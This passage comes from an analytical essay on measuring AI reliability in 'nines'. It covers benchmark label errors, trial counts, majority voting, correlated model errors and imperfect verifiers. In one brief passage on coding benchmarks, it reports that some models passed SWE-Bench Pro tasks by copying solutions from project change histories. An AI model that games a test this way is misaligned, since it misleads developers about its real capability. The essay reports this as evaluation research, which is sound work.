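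*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the apparent errors on six physics benchmarks to the tests. Physicists reviewed 308 of these errors and traced 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

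After the auditors repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and dropped one other, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections, but the auditors had also dropped 86 of the original 202 questions. The model had apparently failed all 86 on every attempt in an earlier run, so dropping them could account for the whole rise.

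Even the corrected scores are below one nine. The figure of 19 also understates how often the model fails, because on four of the benchmarks the physicists examined only questions where every attempt was marked wrong. On the corrected Humanity's Last Exam questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 21% of attempts but solved 91% of the questions at least once in four attempts. Much of its remaining error is therefore inconsistency on problems it can solve.

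Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning its contents had leaked into training data, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because they required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen.

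If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, and no model could pass a broken task, scores could not exceed about 70%, or half a nine. A model can exceed such a limit by finding or memorising the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Agreement with a benchmark's wrong answers is a warning sign. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a statistical method to the answers of 114 models to find likely labelling errors in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 strongest candidates, 95% were real errors. One leading reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark could explain the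 difference.

Wrong labels rarely account for all of a model's measured error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 image classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. The five most accurate made 42% to 48% of their errors on images flagged as mislabelled. Removing those errors would add at most about 0.3 nines to their measured accuracy.

### How many trials does it take to show a nine?

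Even a test with a perfect answer key may have too few questions to demonstrate high reliability. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a run without failures is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Each additional nine takes ten times as many trials, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

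| Success rate to be shown | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

OpenAI's o1 made no errors on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions at its high reasoning setting. The upper bound on its error rate is still 1.1%, so the result does not quite establish two nines. Vendrow and colleagues' fifteen cleaned benchmarks contain 3,000 questions. A model that answered all of them correctly would only just establish three nines, and only as an average over that mixture of tasks.

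The answer key's error rate has to be lower than the failure rate the test is meant to show. If one key in a thousand is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about three times in 3,000 trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate will rise from 0.1% to about 0.26%. Asking the same 30 questions 100 times each also gives 3,000 trials, but they show how consistent the model is on those questions and little about its failures on others.

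Small tests can also make error appear to plateau when it is still falling. Suppose a new model cuts the true error rate from 1% to 0.5%. On 1,000 questions, the expected number of failures falls from ten to five, but each count typically varies by two or three by chance. The new model could therefore appear no better than the old one.

The way models solve questions can still reveal differences in ability after their scores have converged. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts, using only correct answers to easy questions. These comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder questions with less than a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that had only the scores. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method can fail when training changes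 substantially.

### When the prompt does not determine the answer

A model cannot reliably give the expected answer if the prompt leaves several answers open. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the output that the input can resolve:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the input and Y is the desired output. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is how much the input reduces that uncertainty. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

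Suppose a patient could have any of eight equally likely diseases, which is three bits of uncertainty. If the symptoms in the prompt narrow the choice to two, they resolve two of the three bits, and R* is 67%. A blood test that distinguishes the two diseases would resolve the last bit and raise R* to 100%. Majumdar calls this part of the shortfall the resolvable gap because more context closes it, such as a test result, a retrieved document or the answer to a follow-up question.

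The rest is the subjective gap. If readers disagree about the best ending for a story, the model can't learn from any document which ending is correct. A particular reader's taste belongs to the resolvable gap, since the reader could describe it. An arithmetic question fully determines its answer, so it has neither gap.

R* is a share of information, so it can't be converted directly into a success rate or a number of nines. In these invented tasks, all answers are equally likely at first and only one is correct:

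| Possible answers before the prompt | Possible answers after the prompt | R* | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 64 | 4 | 67% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 90% | 50% |

When only one answer counts, the lowest possible error is one minus the average probability of the most likely answer given the prompt. R* does not determine this error floor.

Majumdar derives a lower bound on the failure rate from R*, but it is informative only for tasks with very varied outputs and little tolerance for deviation. In the disease example, where the answer is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is below zero, although even the best model would fail half the time. Majumdar acknowledges that the bound is trivial for tasks whose answers are nearly determined. These include many of the tasks where people want several nines.

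R* also depends on which outputs count as the same. Many programs can meet one specification, so the prompt does not determine the exact code. The ceiling reaches 100% only if all programs that pass the tests count as one answer. Similarly, a model could satisfy every reader of its stories without ever producing the story an evaluator had in mind.

Majumdar offers evidence that ceilings differ between tasks by comparing the best scores on benchmarks of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The comparison uses a saturation index that is high when the first and fifth best models have similar scores. Mathematics benchmarks with high saturation had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation. Results for question answering were mixed. On some of the more ambiguous benchmarks, the models had similar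 scores that were well below perfect.

This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Five models can have similar scores because their developers use similar data and methods, or because the test has faulty questions. The index also makes it easy for a test to count as saturated, because it divides the gap between the two scores by a standard error calculated as if the test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. On a test with 1,000 questions, scores of 70% and 66% count as high saturation (0.89). With the ordinary standard error, the index would be about 0.03, a low value. The standard error calculation also treats every score as a share of correct answers, even when the score is a rating of a story.

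A better way to test for a task limit is to give the same prompt to several well-informed people. If they disagree, researchers can add context and see whether their answers converge. Disagreement that persists with full context suggests that the right answer is partly subjective, unless some of the people have made mistakes.

### Plateaus that moved with the training recipe

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of finished models do not exceed, and called this the capability boundary. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

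boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, and the curve levels off at y₀ + L. The constants a and β determine where the curve rises and how steeply.

To check whether these boundaries last, they fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four benchmarks covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These periods ended in March 2025, but the old boundaries also held for most tasks when they evaluated 2,400 other models released up to March 2026.

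The main exception was the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition math problems, where the boundary kept rising. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, or from almost zero nines to 1.2. So a plateau in the early results would have reflected the training methods of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the score for the same size rose from 15% to 52%, so small models still have a much lower limit there.

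Post-training probably accounts for much of this difference. On MMLU-Pro, models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary for post-trained models, while on MATH they were far below it. Even a stable boundary only describes what developers have achieved so far, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe or architecture could raise it.

Reinforcement learning has plateaus of its own, and they also depend on the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues changed the numerical precision, the fitted ceiling for their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 52% to 61%. Three repeated runs put the margin of error of such ceilings at about two percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. Several other changes also raised the ceiling:

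- Some training objectives, the formulas that turn rewards into updates of the model, had much higher ceilings than the one used in a popular recipe.
- Larger batches of problems slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling.
- Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens had the same effect.
- A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

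If the ceiling rises with model size, wrong labels or missing information in the test problems cannot be its only cause. Other changes, such as different ways of scaling the rewards, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, undoing any one of them usually left the ceiling almost unchanged, so further adjustments of the same kind may do little to raise that model's ceiling.

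A good fit to an S-shaped curve does not show that a ceiling exists. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both closely approximate the same stretch of training. This explains why their two early fits were hard to tell apart.

Their experiments also suggest one way the training method can create a limit. They counted the distinct strategies in a Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, and the average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question. On many mathematics tests, the trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt but was less likely to solve a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training suppresses every strategy that works on some type of problem, the model will keep failing on those problems under more of the same training,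 even though the original model could sometimes solve them.

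## How many nines can majority voting buy?

Majority voting means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. When attempts fail independently, a few extra votes add a nine. On real questions, the error stops falling once it reaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. In several published tests, this happens before the second nine. Voting has worked best on a long task that researchers could split into tiny steps.

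### Independent attempts

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p. A majority of n votes, with n odd, fails when more than half of the votes are wrong:

error = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − p)^j · p^(n−j), summed over every j above n/2

With p = 0.9, a majority of three votes is wrong if exactly two votes are wrong (probability 0.027) or all three are (0.001), for a total error of 2.8%. Five votes bring the error to 0.86%, nine to 0.089% and thirteen to 0.0099%, so each additional nine takes about four more votes.

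With many votes, each extra vote multiplies the error rate by about 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.6 in this example. The error rate therefore falls exponentially, and each additional nine takes about the same number of extra votes. That number depends heavily on how accurate a single attempt is.

| Success rate of one attempt | Extra votes per nine, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 60% | 113 |
| 70% | 26 |
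| 80% | 10 |
| 90% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 1.4 |

Going from one nine to two this way takes five times the compute per question. At the median exponent that Krajewski and colleagues measured, the same step takes about 250,000 times the training compute. The two multiples are not directly comparable, because a developer trains a model once but runs the extra votes on every question.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread out. Wang and colleagues applied this to language models in 2022 with a method called self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 11 points on SVAMP, without retraining.

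### Why the error levels off

Repeated votes on one question show which answer the model gives most often. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. With enough votes, the right answer almost certainly wins if it is the most probable one, and almost certainly loses if some wrong answer is more probable. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) extends the result to a whole test, where accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers.

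The error floor is therefore the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. In the invented example below, each question has two possible answers. The middle column repeats the ideal case. In the last column, attempts succeed 90% of the time on 97% of the questions and 30% of the time on the other 3%.

| Votes | Every question at 90% | 3% of questions at 30% |
|---|---|---|
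| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.089% | 2.79% |
| 13 | 0.0099% | 2.82% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3% |

With unlimited votes, the error in the last column is 3%, or 1.5 nines, which is slightly higher than with nine votes. By nine votes, the majority is right on nearly all the easy questions, so further votes mainly reduce its chance of getting the hard ones right by luck.

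Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this reversal in GPT-3.5. On 500 fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. Voting reliably chose the right verdict on a question that the model answered correctly 67% of the time, but it reliably chose a wrong verdict on another question because the model gave that verdict 56% of the time and the right one 34% of the time.

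They also derived the best number of votes for a two-answer test that mixes easy and hard questions. If a share a of the questions is easy, with success probability p₁, and the rest are hard, with success probability p₂, then

best number of votes ≈ 2 · ln[ a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the example in the table, this gives 9.8, which is close to the actual best odd number, nine. Accuracy can switch between rising and falling more than once if difficulty varies in a more complicated way. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) covers cases where it does so infinitely often.

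Declines like the one in GPT-3.5 appear to be exceptions. *Best-of-∞* (2025), which tested an open-weight OpenAI model on four datasets, reports that accuracy generally rises with the number of votes. But accuracy approaches a limit, which can be low on hard questions.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a clear majority is wrong. Students on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. More votes would almost never change those answers. GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1 was no more accurate.

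Some of these errors come from the test, since a few questions seem to be ambiguous or mislabelled. Others depend on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across orders on only 56% of the questions. Shuffling the options between votes might therefore break up some majorities for a wrong answer, although GPT-4.1's accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower on the shuffled questions.

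Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulations, stopping at a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to 20 without raising the error.

### Solving a problem at least once

A model can produce the right answer many times without that answer winning a majority vote. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The share of problems with at least one correct solution, pass@k, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000, a gain of one nine. They also tried to pick the correct answers by majority vote and with a reward model. Over the same range, the best improvement from any of these methods in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%, less than a hundredth of a nine.

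Most of the rare correct answers came from sound reasoning rather than luck. Brown and colleagues read 15 correct solutions to school mathematics problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts. The reasoning was sound in 11, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. A method that recognised sound reasoning could therefore close much of the gap, which counting votes cannot do.

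Brown and colleagues found that −ln(pass@k) often falls approximately as a power law in the number of attempts. This is puzzling, because the chance that k independent attempts at one problem all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law when averaged across problems.

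The power law comes from a small number of very hard problems. Let p be the model's success rate on a problem in a single attempt. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k but few of those well below it, so the average failure rate roughly tracks the share of problems with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0, this share falls as k^(−b), and each additional nine takes 10^(1/b) times as many attempts.

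If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that b = 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Reaching one nine takes 9 attempts, two takes 99 and three takes 999. This resembles the long-tail explanation of training curves, with rarely solved problems in place of rare situations.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires this kind of distribution near zero. A forecaster can therefore estimate b from the distribution of single-attempt success rates. On synthetic data, the relative error of this method was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the pass@k curve.

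The same distribution affects voting differently. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts adds to pass@k after a few thousand samples, but majority voting still gets it wrong if any wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

### When different models make the same mistake

Polling several models instead of one would help if they failed on different questions or gave different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the other (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often.

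More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because when two strong models both give the right answer to a mislabelled question, they are counted as making the same mistake. But if the pattern is real, voting across models becomes less useful as the models improve.

Ding's smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected from their general preferences for certain options. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was six out of twelve, which could be chance.

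*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on an actual vote. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Method | Accuracy | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% | 0.6 |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% | 0.8 |
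| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 1.0 |
| At least one model right | 98.4% | 1.8 |

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, and a vote among only the strongest might have done better, so their conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. But 15 independent voters, each 75% accurate, would together reach about 98%, even if all their wrong votes went to the same option. Shared mistakes therefore reduced this group's reliability by about one nine.

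*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) provides a way to calculate such losses. Each model has a hidden score on each question and fails when the score is below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models, for example because a question is misleading, and the rest is independent. Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that is common, and e the error rate of a single model. With two possible answers and equally accurate models, the error of an unlimited number of voters is

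error floor = Φ( Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that each fail 10% of the time:

| Common share ρ | Error floor | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025% | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.3% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 |

At ρ = 0.3, majority voting can add only one nine, no matter how many models vote. Adding a less accurate model that makes different mistakes can then improve reliability more than adding another strong one.

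### A million steps without an error

The best result for voting comes from MAKER, a system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves the stack from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and in this test a single wrong move counted as failure.

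MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. No prompt contains a long history, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

For each move, MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single response is right with probability p and all wrong responses agree (the worst case), the chance of accepting a wrong move is

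step error = (1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This is close to (1 − p)^k when errors are rare. With one error in 1,000 responses, roughly the rate for the model they chose, the formula gives:

| Lead required, k | Error per move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10^(−456) |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

For each move, requiring one more vote of lead adds about three nines and takes only about one more call. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of four. Total compute is proportional to s · ln(s) for a task of s moves.

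Splitting the task into single moves reduces the compute needed. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two correct responses would rarely match from start to finish. At the same error rate per move, the task would take more than 10,000 times as much compute, according to the formulas.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, and required a lead of three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using roughly three million calls. With 95% confidence, its error rate per move is below about 1 in 350,000, which is at least 5.5 nines of reliability, compared with about three for a single response. Voting therefore added at least 2.5 nines per move for about three times the compute. The moves are so alike, however, that this is weak evidence about other tasks.

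Errors in different votes were not automatically independent. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted responses often contained confused reasoning. MAKER discarded both kinds instead of repairing them, which greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 votes to settle, for no apparent reason.

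The method works only if someone knows how to divide the task into small steps, the model can carry out each step, and the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one on every step. Towers of Hanoi easily meets the first condition because it has a known algorithm, which the prompt supplied. In a preliminary test without a fixed plan, a version of MAKER that also voted on how to split up the problem solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of six-digit ones.

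The third condition can fail even when the first two seem to hold. *LEAD* (2026) applied the same voting rule to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of checkers must swap sides. Errors were concentrated on a few hard steps, where the model kept choosing the same wrong move, and more votes did not help. If the model's most common answer is wrong on one step in a million, a million-step task will usually contain at least one such step, and requiring a larger lead in the vote, however large, will not correct the error.

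### Voting at the key decisions

MAKER votes on every step, but many tasks may have only a few steps where a mistake matters. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this is true of ordinary text. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, and they propose dividing a text of n tokens into k key tokens and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

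Here e_key and e_non are the error rates on key and non-key tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. If every token has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the whole text is correct only 0.004% of the time. If only 90 key tokens carry that risk and the others are safe, the whole text is correct 40% of the time. A best-of-three vote on each key token, with independent errors, would cut the risk per key token to 0.03% and raise the chance of a correct text to 97%.

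Extra samples therefore help most at decision points. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that raised GPT-4's success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74% by exploring several branches where the model was uncertain. MAKER's rule also uses more compute on uncertain steps, since a disputed move receives more votes than an easy one.

The theory combines other people's results, and nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The paper's formula also overstates the benefit of voting. With independent errors, it gives the probability that every sample is wrong, but a majority vote can fail when just over half the samples are wrong.

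Arbuzov and colleagues accept that voting helps only with errors that vary from sample to sample. If the model lacks a fact, all the samples tend to be wrong in the same way, and the researchers have no test that distinguishes the two kinds of error in advance. A developer can measure how often voting fails on questions with known answers, but can't tell from the samples alone whether a unanimous answer is correct or a shared mistake.

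## What can an imperfect verifier add?

A verifier is any test or model that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as unit tests for code or a second language model acting as a judge. Unlike a majority vote, it can pick out a correct answer that the original model rarely gives. A verifier that passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten adds about one nine to the reliability of the answers it accepts. Further verifiers add much less if they accept the same wrong answers. Resampling until an answer passes loses most of the benefit on hard questions.

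### The odds rule

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and a verifier passes correct answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f. A share p · t of all answers is right and passes, and a share (1 − p) · f is wrong and passes. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

odds after = (p · t) / ((1 − p) · f) = odds before · (t/f)

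If an answer has probability p of being correct, its odds before checking are p/(1 − p). A verifier that accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f multiplies those odds by t/f when it accepts. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves this rule and bases a theory of combining unreliable problem-solvers on it. At 90% accuracy, the odds are 9 to 1. A verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.1 raises them to 90 to 1, or 98.9% accuracy, a gain of 0.96 nines. When errors are rare, the odds are close to one divided by the error rate, so a verifier adds about log₁₀(t/f) nines.

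The reliability of accepted answers depends only on the ratio t/f. A verifier with t = 0.5 and f = 0.05 also gives 98.9%, but it accepts only 45.5% of the answers instead of 91%, so the model needs twice as many attempts to get one accepted.

Language models acting as judges can have much lower ratios. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published verdicts from eight such judges on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge passed 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8, which is worth about a quarter of a nine.

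### Shared blind spots

A second verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.1 would raise the odds from 90 to 900, or 99.89% accuracy, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Independence means that the second verifier is no more likely to accept a wrong answer that the first one accepted than any other wrong answer.

Suppose instead that a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and that five of the wrong answers contain a mistake that none of the verifiers can detect. Each of the other 95 has a 5.3% chance of passing any one verifier. A single verifier still passes about ten wrong answers, as before, but adding more verifiers helps much less because those five always pass.

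| Verifiers | Wrong answers left, independent mistakes | Success rate | Wrong answers left, shared blind spot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 10 | 98.9% | 10 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.89% | 5.3 | 99.4% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 99.99% | 5.0 | 99.4% |

With the shared blind spot, the second verifier adds 0.3 nines instead of one, and the third adds almost nothing. In general, if a share m of the wrong answers passes every check, verifiers can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is correct by at most 1/m, no matter how many are used.

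*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives this limit and also analyses a milder case, in which some wrong answers fool the verifiers more easily than others. The wrong answers that survive the early checks are the most deceptive, so each later check removes a smaller share of them. In Han's example, half of the answers are right at first, one check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and the verdicts of two checks on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, five would give 99.8% reliability and ten would give 99.9994%, but with the correlation they give 95.3% and 98.2%.

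In this example, error falls as a power law in the number of checks, with an exponent of about 1.6, so each additional nine eventually takes about four times as many checks. If the verifiers also reject correct answers, requiring more of them to agree can lower reliability.

Experiments with real judges have found that their errors are strongly dependent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Han recommends using a different model family, medium or source of evidence, but these results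 suggest that changing the model family will often not be enough.

Asking for more verdicts can still help, but not on every task. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the pass rate of wrong answers slightly more than the rate for right answers, so the odds ratio fell. On GPQA's science questions, however, nine verdicts cut the pass rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

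### Why resampling has a ceiling

A developer can let the model try again whenever the verifier rejects an answer. On a single question, more attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. After N attempts, the chance of ending with a right answer is

success = P · (1 − (1 − q)^N)

where q = p · t + (1 − p) · f is the chance that one attempt passes, and P = p · t/q is the share of passing answers that are right. With unlimited attempts, success approaches P. This ceiling is low on hard questions, as the table shows for a verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.1.

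| Success rate of one attempt | Share of passing answers that are right | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 |

Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on 90% of questions and 1% of the time on the other 10%. One attempt per question gives 89.2% accuracy. If the developer keeps only the answers the verifier accepts, 98.8% of them are right, but about a tenth of the questions have no answer. If the model instead keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, accuracy is only 90.8%, because the extra attempts mostly go to hard questions and produce wrong answers that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect, showing that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

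*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws") measured this ceiling on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The verifier was each benchmark's ordinary unit tests, and a much larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling against those tests could bring these models up to GPT-4o's level. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling.

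They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. If the penalty is c, accepting a program has positive expected value only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). At a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%. In the table above, an accepted answer meets this threshold when the model succeeds half the time, but not when it succeeds a tenth of the time. Each rejected attempt is evidence that the question is hard, so it is better to stop after a few. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with free computation. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. At lower penalties, the best limit was much higher for some model families than for others.

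The exact limits are specific to these tests and to models from 2024, but any verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers has a ceiling. Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 models on HumanEval, the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. If the tests pass every correct program, they add 1.8 nines for Vicuna-7B but only half a nine for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are still more reliable because it writes far fewer wrong ones.

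A developer therefore has to measure f again for each new model, using that model's own mistakes. This gets harder as models improve. Showing that f is below 1% requires the verifier to reject 299 wrong answers without accepting any, and a model with 99% accuracy needs about 30,000 attempts to produce that many.

### Trained verifiers and self-checking

Models are often poor at checking their own work. Han cites measurements in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors on average, but caught the same errors in text from an outside source. Since 2025, researchers have improved on this by training models specifically to verify.

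Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons at length about whether a solution is correct. On solutions to AIME 2024 problems, training raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5%. Taking the majority of up to 64 verdicts per solution raised accuracy to 97.5%, where it levelled off. On AIME 2025, which they had not used to select the model, accuracy levelled off at 96.0%. They attribute the remaining failures to biases in the model that more verdicts cannot remove.

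A verifier that judged both right and wrong answers with 96% accuracy would have a ratio of 24, worth 1.4 nines once errors are rare. The measured gain in solved problems was smaller. Using Heimdall to choose among many attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 54.2% to 83.3%, or from 0.3 to 0.8 nines. Some of the gap probably comes from hard problems, for which the model produces few or no right solutions. When the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the solutions, the score reached 93%.

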